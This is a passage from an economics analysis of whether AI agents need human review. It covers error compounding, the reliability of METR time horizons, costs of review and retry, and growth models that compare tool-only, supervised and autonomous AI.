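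Firms can also review only some decisions. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose sending a decision to a person when past records contain too few similar situations, when the usual next step is unclear, or when a lot of money is at stake. Their formula for total cost includes a cost for each decision the agent makes, a higher cost for each decision a person makes, and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. Letting the agent decide more often saves labour but exposes the firm to more errors.

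Pal and Bhattacharya apply the method to 251,734 cases in a multinational's purchasing records. Classifying situations only by the current activity gives 42 categories, but adding details such as the item type and the money involved gives 668. With the detailed categories, under 2% of next-step decisions had fewer than 50 precedents, and about 12.5% had fewer than 1,000. Most decisions therefore had many precedents, and the share that needs a person depends on how many the firm requires. Their simulated agent counts as right when it matches the next step in the records, so the test can't detect staff mistakes.

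Selective review saves money because nobody checks the routine decisions, so the agent makes those unsupervised. Requiring a person to review every decision would rule out this design and would cost the firm most in departments where nearly every case is routine.

### How errors compound over a long job

Small error rates matter even more over 100 steps than in the earlier 20-step example. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake has about a 37% chance of completing the job correctly (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

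An agent can also reach 90% by correcting its own errors. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong. If it repairs half, it completes the job about 61% of the time. To repair an error, the agent needs some sign that it made one. A failed software test provides that sign, but a payment to the wrong supplier may look the same as a payment to the right one.

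For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, read transcripts of AI agents' failed attempts. They found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. But agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information.

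A person can supply the missing feedback partway through. Suppose someone checks the 100-step job after every 10 steps, catches every error and sends back only the faulty block. The agent then finishes in about 111 steps on average. If the person checks only at the end and the agent has to start again after any error, the average is about 273. Occasional supervision can therefore save more work than it adds, if the reviewer can judge half-finished work and doesn't spend too long catching up each time.

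### The cost of a successful long task

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Using METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. If *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's horizon, its chance of success is:

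0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. Under this formula, an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many necessary steps and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

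Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that failure becomes less likely as a task proceeds. Hamilton's curve replaces *t*/*T* in the formula with (*t*/*T*)^*k*. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a smaller *k* gives a failure rate that falls over time. Ord reads Hamilton's estimates of *k* as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

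Compared with the constant rate, the new curve predicts that agents will succeed more often on long tasks and less often on short ones. Under the constant rate, an agent's horizon at 80% reliability should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. With a *k* of 0.6, it should be less than a sixth. METR's researchers reported that the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is between the two predictions.

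Either curve implies that a firm can leave an agent alone only on tasks far shorter than its headline horizon. In the earlier example, review stops paying for itself at 94% reliability. An agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches that level on tasks of up to about 86 minutes under the constant rate, but only about 17 minutes under the declining one. At 99%, the limits are 14 minutes and less than one minute. Ord adds that a third curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He therefore calls estimates at this level "deeply uncertain", yet most decisions to remove a reviewer depend on them.

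Where someone checks the result, the firm can instead let the agent fail and try again. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg 2026) combines Ord's original model with the cost of computing. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. The agent's cost per success rises exponentially because longer tasks take more attempts, so past some length the agent costs more than the person.

In the next table's example, a person costs $100 an hour. For each hour of task length, an attempt by the agent costs $10 in computing and $20 in review. The reviewer always recognises a failure, and every new attempt has the same chance of success.

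| Task length, compared with the agent's horizon | Success, constant failure rate | Success, declining rate (*k* = 0.6) | Cost per task-hour, constant rate | Cost per task-hour, declining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | $36 | $41 |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | $60 | $60 |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | $120 | $86 |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | $480 | $147 |

With a constant failure rate, the agent is cheaper than the person on tasks up to about 1.7 times as long as its horizon. Free computing would raise that limit only to about 2.3 times, because the firm would still pay to review every failed attempt. Doubling the agent's horizon would double the break-even task length. With a declining failure rate, the limit is higher but still exists.

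Real agents may also become more expensive per hour of human work they replace as tasks approach the limit of what they can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read prices off a METR chart of 2025 models. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as the human engineers. Ord warned that METR's prices for some OpenAI models were only estimates and that the true costs might be several times lower.

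After an agent fails a task, a second attempt is probably less likely to succeed than the first was. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent keeps failing the same tasks, paying for another attempt wastes money. The firm would do better to learn which tasks the agent can handle and give the others to people.

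Zhao also shows why Hamilton's curve doesn't prove that agents become safer as they proceed. If each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks have much higher rates than others, averaging them produces a curve that looks like a declining rate, as Ord had noted in a footnote in 2025. Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations and found no evidence that the rate declines within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, but this depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, that result disappeared for tasks whose length was measured by timing people. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that has worked well for ten hours needs less supervision in the eleventh.

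### The ceiling on output per person

Gwern's arithmetic about speed also applies to output per person. If a person must still spend a share *s* of the original working time on each job, output per person can rise to at most 1/*s* times its original level, even with a perfect AI.

Suppose an invoice used to take a clerk 10 minutes. With a strict tool, the clerk spends 1 minute deciding and 1.5 minutes entering and sending things, so *s* is 25% and output can rise fourfold. A loose tool does the entering and sending, which leaves only the minute of deciding, so output can rise tenfold. If a supervised agent groups the invoices so that the clerk needs only 15 seconds for each, output can rise fortyfold. These times are invented, but the example shows that having the AI carry out approved steps can matter more than removing approval. The clinician in Huang and colleagues' example still needed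 68% of the original time with the AI, which limits output to about one and a half times its original level.

The gain from removing the human depends on how much work the firm has. A loose tool with a tenfold ceiling on output saves 90% of the clerk's time, so on a fixed number of invoices an unsupervised agent can save only the remaining 10%. But if the firm has an almost unlimited supply of useful work, the difference between ten and forty times the output is very large. Firms can also lower *s*, and so raise the ceiling on tools, by making checking easier with automatic tests, clearer summaries and better displays.

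### Catalini and co-authors on cheap work and costly checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop this limit on human attention into a theory of the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI can do more work that nobody can afford to check. Firms that use AI for this work anyway keep the profits, while other people bear much of the damage. They predict that measured output could rise sharply while much of it fails to give people what they wanted.

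They divide work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether it is affordable to verify. Work that is both falls in the "safe industrial zone", and work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in the "runaway risk zone". They say chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code succeeded first because people could check the results in seconds. That history fits their theory and the simple review rule equally well.

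Catalini and colleagues also expect human review to weaken over time. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating their jobs reduces the future supply of reviewers. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Both effects would raise *s* or reduce the share of errors caught. They also name three things that could prevent this: tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect, simulated practice that trains experts faster, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when supervision lapses.

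The theory assumes that the cost of checking can't fall as quickly as the cost of execution. A sustained fall in the human time needed per unit of AI work, with no increase in missed errors, would be evidence against this. The theory also treats the last remaining human oversight as a severe bottleneck, even if AI does 99% of the work. But by the 1/*s* rule, if people are still needed for 1% of the original time, output per person could rise a hundredfold despite this bottleneck.

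The theory also assumes that AI can't reliably check AI, because the two systems share blind spots. The extent of this overlap can be measured. If an agent makes errors on 5% of jobs and an independent checker misses a fifth of them, 1% of jobs go out wrong. If shared blind spots make the checker miss four fifths, 4% do. If AI checkers missed few more errors than independent ones would on real work, including rare and costly cases, much of the need for human review would disappear, which would undermine the theory.

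The theory depends most on firms avoiding the cost of their errors. Expensive checking alone doesn't make unchecked work profitable, because a firm can also have a person do the job or leave it undone. In the earlier example, an AI that is right 95% of the time and causes $5,000 of damage per error costs an average of $250 per job without review, whatever review would cost, while a person costs $80. The firm will choose the unchecked AI only if it pays for less than about a third of the damage.

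Insurance and liability law therefore offer a good test of Catalini and colleagues' warning. The warning would be right if unchecked AI spread fastest in work where errors are serious, hard to notice and paid for by somebody else. It would be wrong if firms mostly dropped review where errors do little damage or where the firms themselves pay for it, since the savings there would be real.

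## Economy-wide models with and without autonomous AI

Models of a whole economy include the savings AI brings to each firm, as single-firm models do, but also what people and computers do once they are no longer needed for their old tasks. Two such models from 2025 compare an economy with autonomous AI to one in which AI only assists people. In both models, the economy with autonomous AI produces more. How much more depends on how many AI agents there are and how many tasks still need a person.

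### Co-workers and co-pilots

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) begins with a model of firms that have no AI. Each person has one unit of working time and a knowledge level *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve. A worker takes on a job, such as drafting a contract, and runs into a problem of unknown difficulty. Solving it produces one unit of output, and failing produces nothing.

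A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers with knowledge *z* need help on 1 − *z* of their jobs, so the number of workers that one solver can support is:

*n*(*z*) = 1 / [*h* × (1 − *z*)]

If a request takes half of the solver's time and workers can solve 60% of problems alone, one solver can support five workers. This lets solvers spend all their time on hard problems.

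AI then enters as a set of equally knowledgeable agents, each running on one unit of computing power. Like a person with the same knowledge, an autonomous agent can take on jobs alone, work under a human solver, or advise human workers. A non-autonomous agent, or co-pilot, can only advise, which makes it a tool in the strict sense. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power exceeds what people can use for help and that jobs never run out.

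Output is higher with autonomous AI because co-pilots leave some computers idle. An economy with autonomous AI could copy the co-pilot economy and then put the idle computers to work. This is the same reasoning as Gwern's proof that an agent can match any tool, except that here the extra gain comes from additional labour rather than better decisions.

The least knowledgeable workers are nevertheless better off with co-pilots. Idle computing power costs nothing to rent, so a co-pilot's advice is free and workers keep everything they produce with it. A firm that wants an autonomous agent as an adviser has to pay at least what the agent could earn by working alone. Autonomous agents also compete with people for routine jobs. Experts prefer autonomous AI because it gives them cheap AI workers to supervise, while a co-pilot only competes with them as an adviser.

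One of the paper's illustrations has knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1, an *h* of 0.5 and AI that can solve 85% of problems. Solving the model's equations for that case gives these figures, in units of output:

| | No AI | Co-pilots only | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
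| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Output per person, with 3 AI agents per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |
| Output per person, with 10 AI agents per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 9.21 |

Ide and Talamàs use this contrast to explain why studies of AI assistants often find that the weakest workers gain most, even though, after ChatGPT's release, firms advertised fewer office jobs that required little knowledge. They suggest that the studies measured AI used as a co-pilot, while firms were treating it as a basic co-worker.

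### How much output co-pilots give up

Ide and Talamàs prove that output is higher with autonomous AI but leave measuring the difference to future research, so the proof can't settle whether co-pilots could capture most of the gain. In the example, co-pilots raise output by 26%, while autonomous AI multiplies it almost fivefold with three agents per person and more than thirteenfold with ten. Co-pilots therefore capture about 7% of the gain with three agents and 2% with ten, and their share keeps falling as the number of agents rises. The number of agents is an input to the model, and each extra agent adds 0.85 to output because work never runs out in the model.

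Almost all of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers. Average wages are higher with co-pilots than with autonomous AI (0.87 against 0.71), and the paper proves that co-pilots maximise total labour income. In this model, a tool-only rule would therefore lead to higher wages but lower gross domestic product (GDP) than allowing autonomous AI, so the case for the rule depends on which a government values more.

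The equations also allow an intermediate case, in which AI may take on jobs only under a more knowledgeable person who handles whatever it can't solve. In the example, the most knowledgeable 15% of people would each oversee about 13 AI workers, and everyone else would use a co-pilot. Output per person would be 2.57. This arrangement would capture 73% of the gain from full autonomy with three agents per person, but only 22% with ten, because the experts have no time to oversee more. It resembles a supervised agent, though the expert sees only the problems that the AI passes up and never checks the rest of its work.

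Some of the model's simplifications favour autonomy. A failed job does no harm beyond the lost output, so the model leaves out mistakes such as paying the wrong supplier. An AI worker always recognises when it is stuck. Both assumptions remove the errors that made review worthwhile in the firm-level models.

Another simplification makes co-pilots look less useful. Real workers can ask a chatbot and then a colleague, but workers in the model can ask for help only once per problem, so someone who consults the AI can't then go to an expert. As a result, nobody in the example would use a co-pilot that solved fewer than 36% of problems, even for free, while an autonomous agent of the same ability would still add to output.

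### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma does put a number on the difference. In his Tool World, GDP (*Y*) is:

*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*)

In Agent World it is:

*Y* = *K*^*α* × [*A* × (*L* + *ω* × *N*)]^(1 − *α*)

- *K* is the stock of buildings and machines.
- *L* is the number of human workers.
- *A* is the level of technology.
- *N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is the number of human workers that one agent equals.
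- *α* is 0.35, roughly the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

The only difference is the term *ω* × *N*, which adds AI agents directly to the workforce. Their number depends on the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Agents also begin to replicate in some year between 2026 and 2030, after which their number can grow faster than the stock of hardware.

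Technology improves through research, and each new advance takes more research than the one before. In Tool World, AI makes every human researcher more productive, while in Agent World, AI agents join the research workforce.

Sytsma takes the ordinary economic quantities from data. Population growth, for example, slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year, and researchers start at 0.5% of the workforce. The quantities that describe AI are mostly guesses, and he labels several of them "highly speculative" or "pure speculation". The most important are:

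| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Boost that tools give a human researcher | 10% to 90% |
| Human workers that one agent equals in production (*ω*) | 1 to 10 |
| Human researchers that one AI researcher equals | 1 to 20 |
| Agents per unit of computing hardware | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |

He runs 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing values at random from these ranges. Without AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. Tools add 0.2 percentage points, which makes GDP about 3% larger by 2045. Agent World grows by an average of 5.8% a year, 3.8 points faster than Tool World, though the median difference is 2.6 points.

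By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. Sytsma's full report also gives the figure as "three times", and the online summary gives it as "nearly four times". The comparisons below use 3.6 because it matches the table of results (3.55 before rounding).

Even the average of 3.6 overstates what happens in a typical run. After twenty years of growth at their median rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World, or about 2.1 times at their mean rates. The average is higher because Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs. The number of agents per unit of hardware affects the result most, and the top of its range is a thousand times the bottom.

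In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents that are inefficient and short of computing power. A shortage of agents may leave Agent World behind Tool World, rather than level with it, because in the research equations human researchers get the boost from tools only in Tool World. A real economy with a few inefficient agents could keep using its tools.

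### What the RAND comparison leaves out

The estimate of 0.2 points for tools is low partly because tools affect only research in Tool World. The production equation has no term for them, so a clerk who processes invoices with AI produces no more than one who does it by hand. Sytsma notes that the result is close to Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect over a decade, but Acemoglu's comes from AI's effect on ordinary tasks, which Tool World omits.

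If tools directly made every worker about 2.2 times as productive, Tool World would match Agent World's median growth, even with no additional investment. That is a large gain to expect across the whole economy, but it is well below the ceilings of four and ten times in the invoice example.

Sytsma also defines Tool World as tied to human population growth, so he calls Agent World's advantage "unsurprising". Every assumption favours Agent World, including that its agents are safe and that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. Since its AI is also far more capable than Tool World's, the 3.8 points measure the value of both much better AI and letting it act alone. Sytsma describes the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit.

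Supervised agents fit neither world, because they do production work, which Tool World rules out, and take up human time, which agents in Agent World never do. As a rough estimate from Sytsma's equation, an economy with the same technology and other capital needs about seven times as much effective labour to produce 3.6 times as much. If every worker oversaw seven agents, each as productive as a person, GDP would therefore reach Agent World's average advantage without any unsupervised agents. Matching the median growth rates would take little more than two agents per worker. In the most extreme runs, there are thousands of agents per person, too many for people to supervise.

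One of Sytsma's findings seems to count against such half measures, but it concerns how many AI agents there are, not how closely anyone supervises them. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth rate is more than 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Where they make up less than a quarter, the advantage is marginal, and he concludes that partial integration may capture only a fraction of the benefits. The runs differ because he drew different values for hardware and efficiency, so a low share of AI researchers means that there are few agents.

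Sytsma also calculates that, to make up for the lost growth, Tool World's safety and other benefits up to 2045 would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, with the lower figure applying to a very cautious planner. He considers this threshold relatively modest if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. The model doesn't include that risk, so it can be used to estimate the value of the growth lost in Tool World but not the value of the added protection.

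### Why the slowest task matters

In Agent World, enough AI agents can make up for any shortage of labour. Many economists doubt this, even for very capable AI, because some necessary tasks may remain slow. Even if software designs a house quickly, somebody still has to lay the foundations. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 paper. As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, summarise it, bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, extend that work. In its simplest form, their equation for total output is:

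*Y* = (sum over all tasks of *Y_i*^[(*σ* − 1)/*σ*])^[*σ*/(*σ* − 1)]

Here *Y_i* is the output of task *i*, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of every task but one becomes unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3, based partly on evidence from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

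The immediate gains from automating part of the economy can be small. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts two calculations by Charles Jones. In the first, described in a February seminar summary, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its economy. In the second, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Jones offers the second calculation as an illustration, not a forecast.

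### What bottlenecks do to the value of autonomy

The same equation can compare tools with autonomous AI. Suppose all tasks matter equally and AI can help with a share *β* of them. On those tasks, a tool makes each person ten times as productive, while autonomous AI supplies unlimited output for free. Neither changes productivity on the other tasks.

The result depends on what people do with the time they save. If everyone stays in their old task, the tool multiplies total output by:

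[*β* × 10^(−7/3) + (1 − *β*)]^(−3/7)

If people move to wherever they are most useful, the tool multiplies it by:

[*β* × 10^(−0.7) + (1 − *β*)]^(−1/0.7)

For autonomous AI, the term that starts with *β* disappears from both formulas. With *σ* at 0.3, output compared with an economy without AI is:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Tool, people stay | Autonomous AI, people stay | Tool, people move | Autonomous AI, people move |
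|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 1.35 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.98 | 1.99 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 72 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 720 |

If people don't move to other work, autonomy adds almost nothing until AI can do nearly every task. The tool captures 98% of the gain when AI can do 80% of tasks, and still 83% when it can do 99%. The tool already makes the AI's tasks so fast that the other tasks limit total output, so speeding up the AI's tasks further adds little. A tool that makes people only four times as productive captures 88% of the gain when AI can do 80% of tasks and 71% when it can do 95%.

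If people move to the tasks AI can't do, the bottleneck does much less to keep the tool's share high. That share is 64% when AI can do half of all tasks, 37% at 80% and about 9% at 95%. When AI can do 80% of tasks, about 44% of workers are still operating the tools. Autonomous AI would let all of them help with the remaining tasks, where they are needed most.

Few accountants retrain as electricians within a year, so the first pair of columns is the better guide to the short run and the second pair to the long run. Adding workers also doesn't relieve every bottleneck. Doubling the staff of a clinical trial doesn't halve the time it takes to learn whether patients survive, and retraining workers doesn't create more land.

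Bottlenecks also shrink the gap between Sytsma's two worlds. If AI could do only half of the tasks that make up labour, unlimited agents could raise GDP to at most 1.9 times its original level, with people moving freely and other capital unchanged. The tenfold tool would raise it to 1.6 times. Both figures are far below the average advantage of 3.6 that Sytsma gets by assuming agents can do everything.

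### How quickly the bottlenecks could disappear

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will speed up only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He and Tonetti simulate how long this might take, using a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

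The history behind these simulations is less favourable to tools than the slow forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if the existing machines had improved as fast as they did. When machines get faster at a fixed set of tasks, the remaining tasks soon limit growth, so most growth came from giving machines new tasks. Strictly tool-only AI keeps a person in every task it touches, so over several decades it could slow even ordinary growth. Supervised agents might avoid most of this loss if each person could oversee more and more work, because a task is automated in the model if a machine does it, whether or not somebody checks the work.

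These estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary, and they measured how many tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research feature, which they call a "heroic measurement". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast from a version of their paper available in early March that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. The version of 29 March includes the much faster scenario in which the explosion comes around 2060.

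Some critics accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them much sooner. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor says that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then. If the slower forecasts are right, a government could try a tool-only rule for ten years and give up little while it learned how reliable agents were. On Bayesian Investor's timetable, those ten years could include the period when autonomy becomes most valuable.

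## What task-by-task studies of work imply

Growth models depend on how many tasks AI can do, and economists often just assume a number. Other researchers try to measure it by splitting jobs into tasks and judging each one. Their results show a lot about how much work AI could speed up, but less about whether that work needs a tool or an agent.

### What an exposure score measures

Most of these studies start from O\*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. One of an accountant's tasks, for example, is preparing adjusting journal entries. Raters then decide which tasks are "exposed" to AI. Under a widely used rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

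*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) combines these labels with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. By the paper's count, 44% of O\*NET tasks are exposed, but people were using Claude for only 13%.

The exposure score depends on how much time AI saves, regardless of whether a person or the AI completes the task. An accounting task, for example, gets the same label whether a chatbot halves the time by drafting a journal entry for the accountant to post or an agent halves it by posting the entry directly. The score therefore can't show whether tools could capture nearly all of the gain from exposed tasks or only a small part of it. It also leaves out whether workers want to hand the task over.

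Counting tasks can also misrepresent a whole job. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic reports that in 49% of jobs, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic then weighted each task by how much of the working day it takes and how often Claude succeeds at it. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but they rose in the ranking because it does well at the one that fills most of their day. Microbiologists fell because the half of their tasks that Claude covers leaves out the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

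### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) turns exposure into an estimate for the whole economy. As the forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* explains, the underlying model is complicated but the final equation is simple: multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving there. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, are exposed to AI.
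2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so total costs fall by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gain is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

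Later evidence has weakened all three inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for custom systems. A general language model spreads its development cost over millions of users. The 27% is the average from two experiments with early AI assistants, which were much less capable than current ones. Demirer and colleagues' broader count of exposed tasks is more than double Acemoglu's 20%, though it doesn't weight tasks by economic importance. The next table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. The 50% figures are illustrative, though 50% is also the minimum labour saving for a task to count as exposed under the rubric.

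| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 44% | 23% | 27% | 1.5% |
| More of them profitable | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving | 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
| All three changes | 44% | 50% | 50% | 5.9% |

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but takes its inputs from newer studies. This is sensible because the framework is still useful, but Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate is now too low to be a central estimate.

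Acemoglu's figure is closest to an estimate for tools, because people in both experiments used the AI's suggestions in their own work. His equation also gives a rough estimate of the share of an autonomous agent's gain that a tool would capture. If an unsupervised agent removed all the labour from the same 4.6% of the economy, at no cost and without mistakes, productivity would rise by about 2.5%. On a fixed list of tasks, a tool's share of that gain equals the fraction of labour it saves, so the early assistants would capture 27% and a tool that saved 80% of the labour would capture 80%.

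### Anthropic's higher estimates

Anthropic bases its estimates on what people already do with Claude. Its researchers have Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without AI. They weight the time savings by wages, add them up across the US economy and assume the gain arrives over ten years. They do this separately for Claude.ai chats and for traffic through the API, the interface that lets firms connect Claude to their own software. The table gives the extra growth in labour productivity, in percentage points a year.

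| Estimate | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Also assuming that tasks within a job depend on each other | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The adjustment for failures multiplies each task's time saving by Claude's success rate on it. The last row adds the bottleneck effect from the growth models, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom.

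Anthropic's estimates of 1.8 and 0.6 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year add up to about 20% and 6% over ten years. Acemoglu's 0.66% isn't directly comparable because it measures total factor productivity, which excludes gains from firms buying more equipment. Including those gains would raise his figure to a little over 1%, so even Anthropic's lowest estimate is about five times as high.

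The 1.8 figure is less reliable than its appearance in both columns suggests. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations, and it chose that cutoff because the result matches an earlier estimate of 1.8. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the result to about 5 points. Claude also judged whether its own work succeeded, and the adjustment for failures doesn't subtract the time people spend checking successful work.

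The comparison between the columns is more relevant to autonomy. Firms mostly use the API to automate tasks, while in slightly more than half of Claude.ai conversations people work on something with Claude. The gain in the API column is no larger than in the Claude.ai column, and after adjustment it is smaller, whereas we might expect a larger gain if handing work over were much more productive. This is only weak evidence for tool-only AI, because API traffic covers a narrower set of tasks, nearly half of it is in computing and mathematics, and nobody knows how much of the output a person reviewed.

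Claude's success rate on Claude.ai falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. Anthropic extrapolates that it would reach 50% on tasks that take a person about 19 hours, and suggests that the decline is slow because users break long tasks into smaller steps and correct mistakes. But users may also avoid long tasks that they expect Claude to fail.

### Why chains of tasks favour agents

Acemoglu's equation treats each task separately, so it leaves out the time people spend taking work back from the AI and passing it on. Demirer and colleagues build their theory around the time these handoffs take. In their model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also run several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the last one.

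Suppose a job has four tasks that each take a person 10 minutes, and each handover from AI to a person requires 5 minutes of reading and checking. By hand, the job takes 40 minutes. If AI does all four tasks but hands over to a person after each one, the person spends 20 minutes. If AI does all four in a row and hands over once at the end, the person spends 5 minutes, and with an unsupervised agent the person spends none.

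A tool that stops after every task therefore saves 50% as much as an unsupervised agent, and a supervised agent saves 88% as much. Handovers in the middle of the job account for three quarters of the tool's disadvantage, and the final check accounts for the rest. This is the strongest task-level argument for autonomy, but it mostly supports supervised agents.

A chain's advantage depends on reliability, because one bad step spoils everything after it. The next table uses Demirer and colleagues' assumption that the person always notices a failure and has the AI retry until it succeeds. Each retry requires another 5-minute handover.

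| AI's success on each task | Person's time, checking every task | Checking every two tasks | Checking once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 min | 10 min | 5 min |
| 90% | 22 min | 12 min | 8 min |
| 70% | 29 min | 20 min | 21 min |
| 60% | 33 min | 28 min | 39 min |
| 50% | 40 min | 40 min | 80 min |

The longest chain is clearly best at 90%, but at 60% it saves almost nothing over doing the job by hand, and a check halfway through works better.

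When AI does several steps in a row, it can be worth giving it a step that a person does better. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, the first step takes a person 25 units of time, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 units, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 units, or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. Choosing the faster method for each step separately would leave the first two to the person and take 35.4 units on average. Giving AI all three takes 15.6, even though the chain succeeds on only about a quarter of attempts, because each failure adds only one 4-unit check.

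This example assumes that retries are independent, but in METR's data they mostly weren't. The model also assumes that checking the final result takes no longer when AI has done the earlier steps too. That is reasonable for software with good tests, but someone reviewing a sales forecast may have to recheck the data and the analysis to find a mistake. Demirer and colleagues say their mechanism would still work if each added step required a modest amount of extra checking.

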